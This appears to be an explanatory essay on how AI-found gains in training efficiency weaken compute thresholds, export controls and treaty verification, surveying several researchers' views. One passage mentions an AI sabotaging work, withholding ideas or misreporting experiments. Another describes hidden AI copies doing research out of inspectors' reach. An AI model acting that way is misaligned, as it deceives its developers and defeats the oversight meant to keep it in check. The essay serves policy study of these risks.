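# Efficiency discoveries made by AI and what they do to compute-based governance

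## Compute-based governance and algorithmic efficiency

Compute-based governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers use to build it. "Compute" means the processing used to train or run an AI model. Governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute, and they control exports of AI chips. Researchers have also drafted treaties under which states would inspect one another's data centres. All of these measures depend on a link between the amount of compute a developer has and the capability of the models it can produce.

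Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which weakens the link between compute and capability. For most of the field's history, people found those algorithms, but AI systems have begun to find some of them. This creates a problem even when the systems are honest and do what their developers ask, because a useful result may also make it cheaper for anyone else to train a dangerous model.

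### Why compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP, a count of operations, from FLOPS, the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for the compute used to train a language model, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

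Large runs need many chips because they involve so many operations. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost 800 years on a single chip and about two weeks on 20,000.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that of the three technical inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the only one a government can firmly control. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and require permits and a power supply, so they are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access by disconnecting it. An inspector can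 count chips and look up their speed. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Unlike computing hardware, data and algorithms are not physical objects. Once someone has published a method, others can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem".

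Most proposals regulate the training of models rather than their everyday use because training is easier to detect. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. After training, the model is a file, so a regulator who misses the training run has to look for small machines that could be anywhere.

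Compute is only a proxy for danger, as advocates of compute-based governance concede. Sastry and colleagues note that a state could put a data centre underground, that a picture of a building does not show what its chips are computing, and that some narrow systems may be dangerous despite using little compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global mechanism for pausing AI development, defend the proxy because a FLOP count is objective and a developer can estimate it before training starts. They argue that tests of a finished model come late and can miss dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

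### Three instruments

A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model or training run falls under a duty or a ban. The current example is the European Union's AI Act, one of the compute rules surveyed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the number without a full vote of the Parliament. Developers calculate and report their own FLOP, and according to Ansari, no jurisdiction yet has an independent technical means of checking their figures.

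Export controls act earlier, by limiting who can get the hardware. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the controls, extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access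 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need about a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Verification is how states check that others keep an agreement on AI development. No agreement limits training yet. The United States and China have agreed only to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The current example is therefore a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Barnett, also at MIRI, builds on their proposal. As he describes it, states would ban training runs above a threshold, move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and trace new chips from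 the factory to those sites. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, including research into better algorithms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one state could check another. Inspectors locate the chips by counting them on site and following the supply chain, and set aside facilities that could not support a large run. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, whereas a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip still needs research. One estimate is that the research would take 18 months to four years, and that it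 would take another four years before enough chips carried the meter.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets out of a given amount of compute. Ho and colleagues offer a simple test: one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute bill, so in their example it is two. Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale:

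effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a capability needed 10²⁶ FLOP on the reference date, a method with a tenfold efficiency gain reduces the requirement to 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can then reach that capability without buying more chips, because its effective compute is 10²⁵ × 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 H100s that would have needed about four years for the job can finish it in under five months. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP now has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP and can train a more capable model than before, also without buying more chips. Independent gains multiply, so a later, independent threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

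Ho and colleagues build the same identity into a formula that they can fit to data. They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. It starts from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the error that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. It then replaces N and D with "effective" quantities, N × exp(at) and D × exp(bt), which grow each year even if the real ones stand still. Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the growth rates. Because training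 compute C is about 6ND, effective compute is C × exp((a + b)t), and the exponential is the efficiency gain.

The formula is simplified in that it uses the same efficiency gain for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gain it accounts for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used. A change that produces a tenfold gain in a very large run may therefore produce a much smaller gain in a modest one.

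Several kinds of change improve efficiency, and not all of them affect the FLOP count. A new architecture, or network layout, can lower it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reaches a given error with fewer operations than the recurrent networks that came before it. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of data, lowers the count by reaching the same point in fewer steps. Data selection reduces D, the amount of training data. If a developer drops redundant or poor text and the model learns as much from what is left, the run is shorter. Developers can also divide compute better between model size and data. Researchers at DeepMind published a corrected rule for this in 2022, which is little more than a ratio between the two. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cut the compute for a given result by a factor of two to four at the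 scale of the frontier models of the time.

Post-training is harder to classify. It covers what developers do to a model after the main training run, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimates, along with prompting methods and search. If post-training lifts a small model to the level of a larger one, reaching that level of capability takes fewer training FLOP. But some of the compute saved may only shift from training to use, because a model that reasons at length before it answers uses extra compute every time someone runs it.

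Faster code leaves the FLOP count roughly unchanged. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same attention step (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another) but moves less data between the chip's fast and slow memory. Arithmetic with shorter numbers makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. Changes like these lower cost and time. A developer's total under the European threshold would not change, but the same chips would do more work in a month, which matters for any rule based on the number of chips.

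### A hazardous result from an honest AI

AI-run research is AI research in which AI systems do a large part of the design, coding, experimentation or analysis. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for the claim that this research is progressing rapidly towards full automation.

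Efficiency research by an AI system can create a hazard even when the system is trustworthy and the request is legitimate, though much of the worry about such research concerns what an untrustworthy AI might do with the access it gets. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory does alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Its experiments require training many models, and money is short, so it asks an AI system to find a cheaper way of training them. The system tries a few hundred variations and finds a new optimiser that reaches the same error with a fifth of the compute. It reports accurate measurements and provides working code. The laboratory can now run five times as many experiments. But the optimiser is not restricted to alignment experiments, and a developer elsewhere who could not afford to train a dangerous model may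 be able to do so with the same few lines of code.

The laboratory can keep the method private for a while, but nobody can make it secret again once it gets out. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Barnett rates the ways governments could lose control of AI development by how hard they are to reverse. He rates the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible, losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can respond by lowering its compute threshold or monitoring smaller clusters, but it cannot make a capability require as much compute as it once did.

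Sabotage and deception are ways an AI can fail the people it works for. A system might plant a flaw in the code, hold back its best idea or misreport an experiment. Developers can look for this by repeating the measurements, reading the code and monitoring the system. In the invented case, the system passes all of these checks, which confirm that the optimiser saves the laboratory four fifths of the compute. Everyone else can make the same saving, so a dishonest system that kept the optimiser to itself would have done less damage in this respect.

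Better alignment of the AI doesn't obviously help either. A conscientious system might warn the laboratory about the side effect or decline the job, but the people who set the task would then face the same choice. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. Such a system would have no grounds to refuse efficiency research unless an agreement restricted it.

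Human researchers also make efficiency discoveries. They invented the transformer, for example, which made training cheaper for everyone. AI-run research could change how many such discoveries are made and how governments can restrain them. Barnett notes that the people able to advance the frontier are now few enough for a government to track, for instance through interviews, and that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the work. Such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone", just by running, without another large training run for an inspector to find.

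So a developer may have a valuable research task and an AI system that would do it honestly and well, but the results might also make dangerous training cheaper. There are three views on how much that possibility should count against giving the AI the task. The first is that it should count heavily, and the second is that it should hardly count at all. The third is that the decision should start from the good the research might do, especially for alignment, and what would be lost by holding it back.

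## The case for giving the loss of compute control great weight

Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and their colleagues at MIRI give the loss of compute control great weight because they want governments to keep the ability to stop dangerous AI development. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their earlier work, they compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and concluded that only one avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, the world builds the means to monitor and restrict development (an "off switch") and then probably uses it. Barnett asks for less in *The Closing Window*, arguing that governments should keep the option of restraint even if they see no reason to use it today, because they may later change their minds. On this view, training that needs less compute could permanently remove that option.

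### Why restraint has to act on training

Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent what he calls "catastrophically dangerous" systems. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a system, and models that somebody could modify to do either. An AI that is very good at AI research may therefore qualify even if it could not hurt anyone directly.

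Once a developer has trained such a model, containing it is very hard. It needs only a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere. The weights, or parameters, of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Deleting every copy is also hard, because training normally spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way, and someone at the company could have taken one. Even if a government did delete them all, it might be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

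He concludes that governments should stop anyone from training such models. A training threshold can do this only if dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor and models trained below the threshold are harmless.

### How efficiency gains undermine the threshold

If the law forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold efficiency gain makes it legal to train a dangerous model that used to need 10²⁶, and the government has to lower the threshold. After a further eightfold gain, 100 H100s could complete the run in about a year, at the speed assumed earlier. A lower threshold is little help if nobody knows where those 100 chips are. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. He thinks compute-based governance would probably be infeasible by then.

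Scher and colleagues describe the steady part of this process as a "fast grind". The smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks each year by the same factor as the compute requirement. Barnett cites estimates of that factor ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Eventually ordinary computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

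Steady progress would give some warning, but Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about sudden jumps, such as the transformer. By one estimate, that single invention cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equivalent to around two years of progress. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less compute from the start.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option of restraint, and includes a table showing which may cause or worsen others. The entries below relate most directly to algorithmic progress.

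| Development | Effect | Development affected |
|---|---|---|
| Research restrictions fail | may cause | Continued algorithmic progress |
| States cannot track existing chips | worsens | Continued algorithmic progress |
| States cannot track new chip production | worsens | Continued algorithmic progress |
| Distributed training advances | worsens | Continued algorithmic progress |
| Continued algorithmic progress | worsens | Distributed training |
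| Continued algorithmic progress | may cause | Development of catastrophically dangerous models |
| Development of catastrophically dangerous models | worsens | Failure of research restrictions |

Untracked chips make algorithmic progress more damaging to compute controls because people can use more efficient methods on them undetected. Distributed training splits one run across many small sites, each of which may be legal on its own, and a run that needs less compute needs fewer sites. Some of the entries also form a loop. If research restrictions fail, training takes less compute, and somebody may train a model that can do AI research. That model would make the remaining restrictions harder to enforce. These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, and he gives no probabilities, so the table doesn't show how quickly the loop would run.

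Barnett rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, so the timing of government action matters a great deal. Yet nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict what a model will be able to do before training, or reliably measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself. Governments may not learn that they have passed a point of no return until afterwards. Barnett therefore recommends acting early rather than waiting for clearer signals.

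### Why AI-run research makes it worse

Most AI research currently needs both expert people and compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that once AI models are good enough at research, it will need only compute. Enforcement would then lose much of what it relies on, since inspectors can interview human researchers and reward whistleblowers, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The threat of prison would not deter copies of a model working in a hidden data centre, and the copies would not report their employer to an inspector.

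Hardware limits alone would not fill the gap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. If every researcher had been limited to eight H100s, about half of the 36 would still have been possible. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

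Barnett's estimate could be too low, because he counted only published experiments and missed the compute spent on failed ideas, or too high, because researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully. The compute requirement is also rising. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A hidden AI researcher with a few chips could probably find some improvements but would struggle to tell which ones work at scale.

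Scher also sees an advantage for inspectors, because monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. On declared chips, automated classifiers could look for forbidden research in users' requests and models' outputs. Inspectors could also check that large training runs use no unfamiliar methods, which would stop a covert group from using a monitored cluster to scale up its discovery. These checks would not cover secret data centres, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

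His first safeguard is therefore to prevent anyone from building an AI that can automate the restricted research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. He concedes that testers cannot currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

This defence may also come too late. When Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, "perhaps all of it", when any agreement took effect.

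### The proposal to restrict research

These researchers conclude that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months will probably have to restrict some research as well as chips. The draft treaty would restrict research on new training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute they require, along with research on distributed training and better AI chips. It would not restrict applied work such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Some restricted research could continue under monitoring, but states would ban the rest and forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private company produces it. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider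 it necessary here.

### Will governments want strict restraint?

The argument holds only if governments may one day want strict restraint. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, but they believe that leaders who understood the risk would develop it. If leaders never do, a laboratory that gave up useful research to protect the option of restraint will have given it up for an option nobody used.

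Willing governments might not be able to keep a pause going for long either. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival states that have agreed to pause frontier development. Each is tempted to advance in secret, so each pays for monitoring to deter the other. In his example, a follower that starts six months behind and cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. But compute keeps growing during the pause, and a follower that begins cheating after two years needs less than six months. The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and the states no longer have reason to cooperate.

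Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they are far from the halt of possibly several decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The draft treaty would partly address this by letting the United States and China limit annual chip production, which should slow the compute growth that drives Gan's result.

Gan's model also partly supports the MIRI researchers' view. In it, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Efficiency gains would probably raise that cost, because inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters. So even governments that want only a short pause have a reason to care about efficiency gains.

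Barnett replies that the tools needed for a halt also serve more modest aims. A government that wanted to slow development, require certain safety techniques in training or make some kinds of research more cautious would still have to monitor training within its borders. It would also need some assurance about its rivals, since it could fall behind if it slowed down alone.

This reply gives the argument much wider appeal, but Barnett acknowledges that it doesn't cover every government. A government that relies on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety work, may have little use for comprehensive monitoring. The reply also supports tracking chips better than it supports restricting efficiency research. A government that only wants to steer its largest developers can still find them, because they will keep using large clusters even if training gets cheaper.

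### Is a conservative rule right?

Barnett's advice to act early because nobody can locate the point of no return is also open to challenge. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock object that strict precautionary rules may delay useful innovation and drive development to countries with less oversight. They also argue that a principle based on uncertainty offers little guidance about what to regulate.

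That last objection is strongest here. If any efficiency gain might be the one that puts dangerous training beyond control, a laboratory cannot tell a trivial gain from a serious one. Dangerous training may also be beyond control already, in which case restricting research would achieve much less.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate so that they can respond to a wide range of developments. Barnett's advice for today is similar. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop chip monitoring, follow AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy. He leaves restrictions on efficiency research for the later regime. They therefore disagree mainly about whether preparation is enough if efficiency research continues in the meantime.

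*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* warns that international limits could also concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian regimes or provoke a backlash. Progress might build up during a pause and then harm a society that had not adapted to it. The essay still favours trying hard to make restraint possible. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

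How much weight to give the loss of compute control depends largely on how large the possible loss is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and at that level it is easy to defend giving up valuable research as a precaution. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller has much less reason to do so.

### What follows for the choice of research tasks

Barnett and Scher write for governments, and neither advises laboratories on which tasks to give an honest AI. Barnett leaves the exact scope of research restrictions open, and Scher takes no position on which research an agreement should ban.

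They come nearest in the draft treaty, where Scher and colleagues reject a plan to pause briefly and have AI systems solve alignment. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and that developers might be unable to trust or control them, while stronger systems would be more dangerous to build. They call relying on the plan "an irresponsible gamble". This judgement concerns relying entirely on automated alignment research, and it doesn't settle whether a particular system should run a particular experiment.

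The remaining conclusions are inferences from Barnett and Scher's argument. A laboratory that accepts it should count a training method that needs less compute as a harm of the task that produces it, even if the AI reports everything honestly, and should assume that the harm is permanent once the method spreads. It should worry most about general methods that work in small runs, because those help developers whom inspectors cannot see. A method that saves compute only in one narrow kind of experiment matters much less. If two versions of a task would answer the same alignment question, the laboratory should prefer the one less likely to produce a better general training method. Barnett and Scher give reasons to think the harm is large, but they offer no way to compare it with the value of the alignment research.

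## The case for giving the loss of compute control little weight

There are two arguments for worrying less about efficiency gains than the MIRI researchers do. The first is that compute stays valuable when training gets cheaper, so governments can still achieve a lot by overseeing whoever owns the most of it. The second is that compute limits were a weak safeguard to begin with, or will fade whatever any single laboratory does.

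### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of cheaper training. As efficiency rises, more developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), and a developer with a given amount of compute can reach a higher capability (the performance effect). The paper's model covers both cheaper chips and better algorithms, which together can cut costs quickly. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

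Suppose a large developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one 10²⁵. Capability X needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and a more advanced capability, Y, needs 3 × 10²⁶. Someone then publishes a method that increases efficiency fivefold.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Effective compute before the gain | 10²⁶ FLOP (X only) | 10²⁵ FLOP (neither) |
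| Effective compute after the gain | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (X and Y) | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (X only) |

The small developer gets X through the access effect. The large developer gets Y through the performance effect and still has ten times as much effective compute as the small one. The physical compute needed for X has dropped to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold.

Large compute owners therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. But Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help somebody design a bioweapon. Still, they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

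### The interval before others follow

How long the large developer's head start lasts depends on how fast efficiency rises. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that efficiency rises roughly threefold a year for language models, though this figure is very uncertain. At that rate, if both budgets stay fixed, a developer with a tenth of the compute needs ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years to match what the large developer can do now.

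At that rate, the fivefold gain is worth about a year and a half of ordinary progress. If a capability is still out of both developers' reach after the gain, both will reach it a year and a half sooner, and the interval between them stays the same. The interval shortens if the large developer already has the capability or can reach it immediately after the gain. In the example, the small developer gets X at once instead of waiting another 15 months. The large developer was only a year away from Y, so it gets Y a year sooner, while the small developer gets it a year and a half sooner, and the interval shrinks from about 25 months to 20.

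Pilz and colleagues call this interval the "critical period" and want large developers to use it to prepare everyone else. Developers can test their models for dangerous abilities, warn governments and keep the models' parameters private. They can also build defences, such as tools that find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can restrict the other things an attacker would need, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Even when small developers' models are nearly as good, a company with far more chips can run many more copies for defence.

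But a large developer's lead does not stop a dangerous capability from becoming cheap to develop, and that capability may be just as dangerous when a stronger model exists. Pilz and colleagues accept that defence may fail where the attacker has a natural advantage. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Defence is also harder against an authoritarian state than against an individual, because the state can train models much closer to the frontier. Some defences would need access to private messages or sensitive networks, which governments may be reluctant to grant.

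The model is least reassuring if AI systems above some level of performance are inherently uncontrollable. A responsible leading developer could refuse to deploy such a system, but rising efficiency would eventually let somebody less careful build one. Pilz and colleagues say that governments may need to prepare ways of restricting development in that case, including "moratoria on specific research areas". In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for a wider audience, Heim and Pilz add that it may be rational to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Their work supports overseeing large developers, but not ignoring how quickly small ones catch up.

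### When the gain stays secret

The example assumes that both developers get the new method at the same time. Pilz and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, and their extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), relaxes it. Large developers increasingly keep their improvements to themselves, so other companies have to wait for a leak or discover them independently. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

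If the large developer in the example keeps the fivefold gain secret, it has 50 times the small developer's effective compute instead of ten times. It reaches Y immediately, while the small developer still waits 15 months for X and about three years for Y. A secret gain therefore has a performance effect but no access effect, and a government that can watch large clusters still knows where to look. If the method leaks, the small developer gets X at once. If it leaks straight away, the small developer's wait for Y also falls to about 20 months.

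AI-run research could further widen the gap between the largest compute owners and other developers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that once models can contribute substantially to research on chips or algorithms, those owners could run more of them and improve their own efficiency faster. That would limit dangerous capabilities to fewer developers for longer. But it would also help the leading developer reach those capabilities sooner, and a threshold meant to prevent them would already have failed against that developer. Secrecy would therefore do little to reassure Barnett and Scher, who don't want anyone to train models with those capabilities.

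### Cheaper training and spending on compute

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that better algorithms were more likely to raise spending on compute than to reduce it. They make a very large training run more worthwhile because it produces a better model, and they make AI services cheaper, so businesses use them in place of other things, especially human labour. Many commentators at the time predicted instead that developers would buy fewer chips, which would weaken compute-based governance, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models.

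Whether spending on AI rises when its price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other goods as it gets less expensive. In the standard model where this elasticity is a constant, σ, spending on AI relative to other goods is proportional to p^(1 − σ), where p is the relative price of AI. If the price drops fivefold and σ is 2, relative spending rises fivefold. If σ is 0.5, it falls by more than half. AI's share of the economy grows when its price falls only if σ is greater than one.

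Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as computation became much cheaper. The share then declined, although computation kept getting cheaper, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this kind of saturation if it can replace workers across the economy. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, which leaves room for hardware spending to grow a hundredfold.

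Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains didn't prevent the growth, but it is weaker evidence that they caused it, since investors might have spent heavily anyway.

If the argument is right, export controls will still matter to any country that wants to compete at the frontier, and the largest developers will remain easy to find. But the largest developers' spending does not stop a small developer from training X on the chips it already has. A larger chip industry also gives inspectors more chips to track.

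### Hooker's critique of thresholds

The second argument starts from doubts about compute as a proxy for risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. She calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

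Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such progress to better data and better techniques, many of which require little extra training compute. She cites an estimate that some methods applied after training, such as having a model reason step by step, are worth a 5- to 20-fold gain.

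Comparing the models by size somewhat overstates her case, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

Hooker also finds the FLOP count easy to manipulate. A developer can build on someone else's model, and the rules don't make clear whose operations count. Ansari adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Developers could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data. One biological model exceeded the threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

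If the threshold is arbitrary and dangerous models can already fall below it, a discovery that puts a few more below it does limited damage. Hooker doesn't draw this conclusion. She wants governments to replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to select a top percentile of new models, and to combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

Defenders of thresholds reply that an imperfect proxy can still be useful. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but notes that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves, and that merely requiring large developers to register has very little downside. *Training Compute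 Thresholds* (2024) treats thresholds as one tool among many and recommends more research on measuring effective compute, which accounts for efficiency gains.

These replies work well for rules meant to identify the most advanced models. They and Hooker's adjustable threshold help less with a capability that stays dangerous as the compute needed to produce it falls. A rule that selects the top few per cent of models each year would cover X when it first appeared and drop it once enough better models existed. Her evidence can even support the MIRI researchers, because if better methods are making small models riskier, as she says, the discovery of those methods deserves more attention.

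### Meek models and diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that large developers will eventually lose most of their advantage even if they keep increasing their spending. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on a training run grows 3.57-fold each year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the frontier developer's about 14-fold.

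The difference between their models' prediction errors after t years is

ΔL = A(3.9ᵗ C₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗ C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the starting compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them eventually does too. With these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten. By then the frontier developer is spending about $340 million on a run, while the meek one still spends $1,000.

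The result is sensitive to α, and a small α means that error falls slowly as compute increases. With an older estimate of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years. Their evidence from real models is also mixed. The gap between the best models and those available at a fixed price per use narrowed quickly, but the data on training were inconclusive and tentatively suggested a constant or growing gap. The researchers are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own generated data or by trial and error, since these can go beyond imitating human text.

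*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and two colleagues, shows that convergence depends on how one measures capability. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of tasks a model completes. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate, where C is training compute. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit and appears to grow much faster than that, so the frontier developer keeps its lead on that measure. In chess, engines may keep improving with more compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

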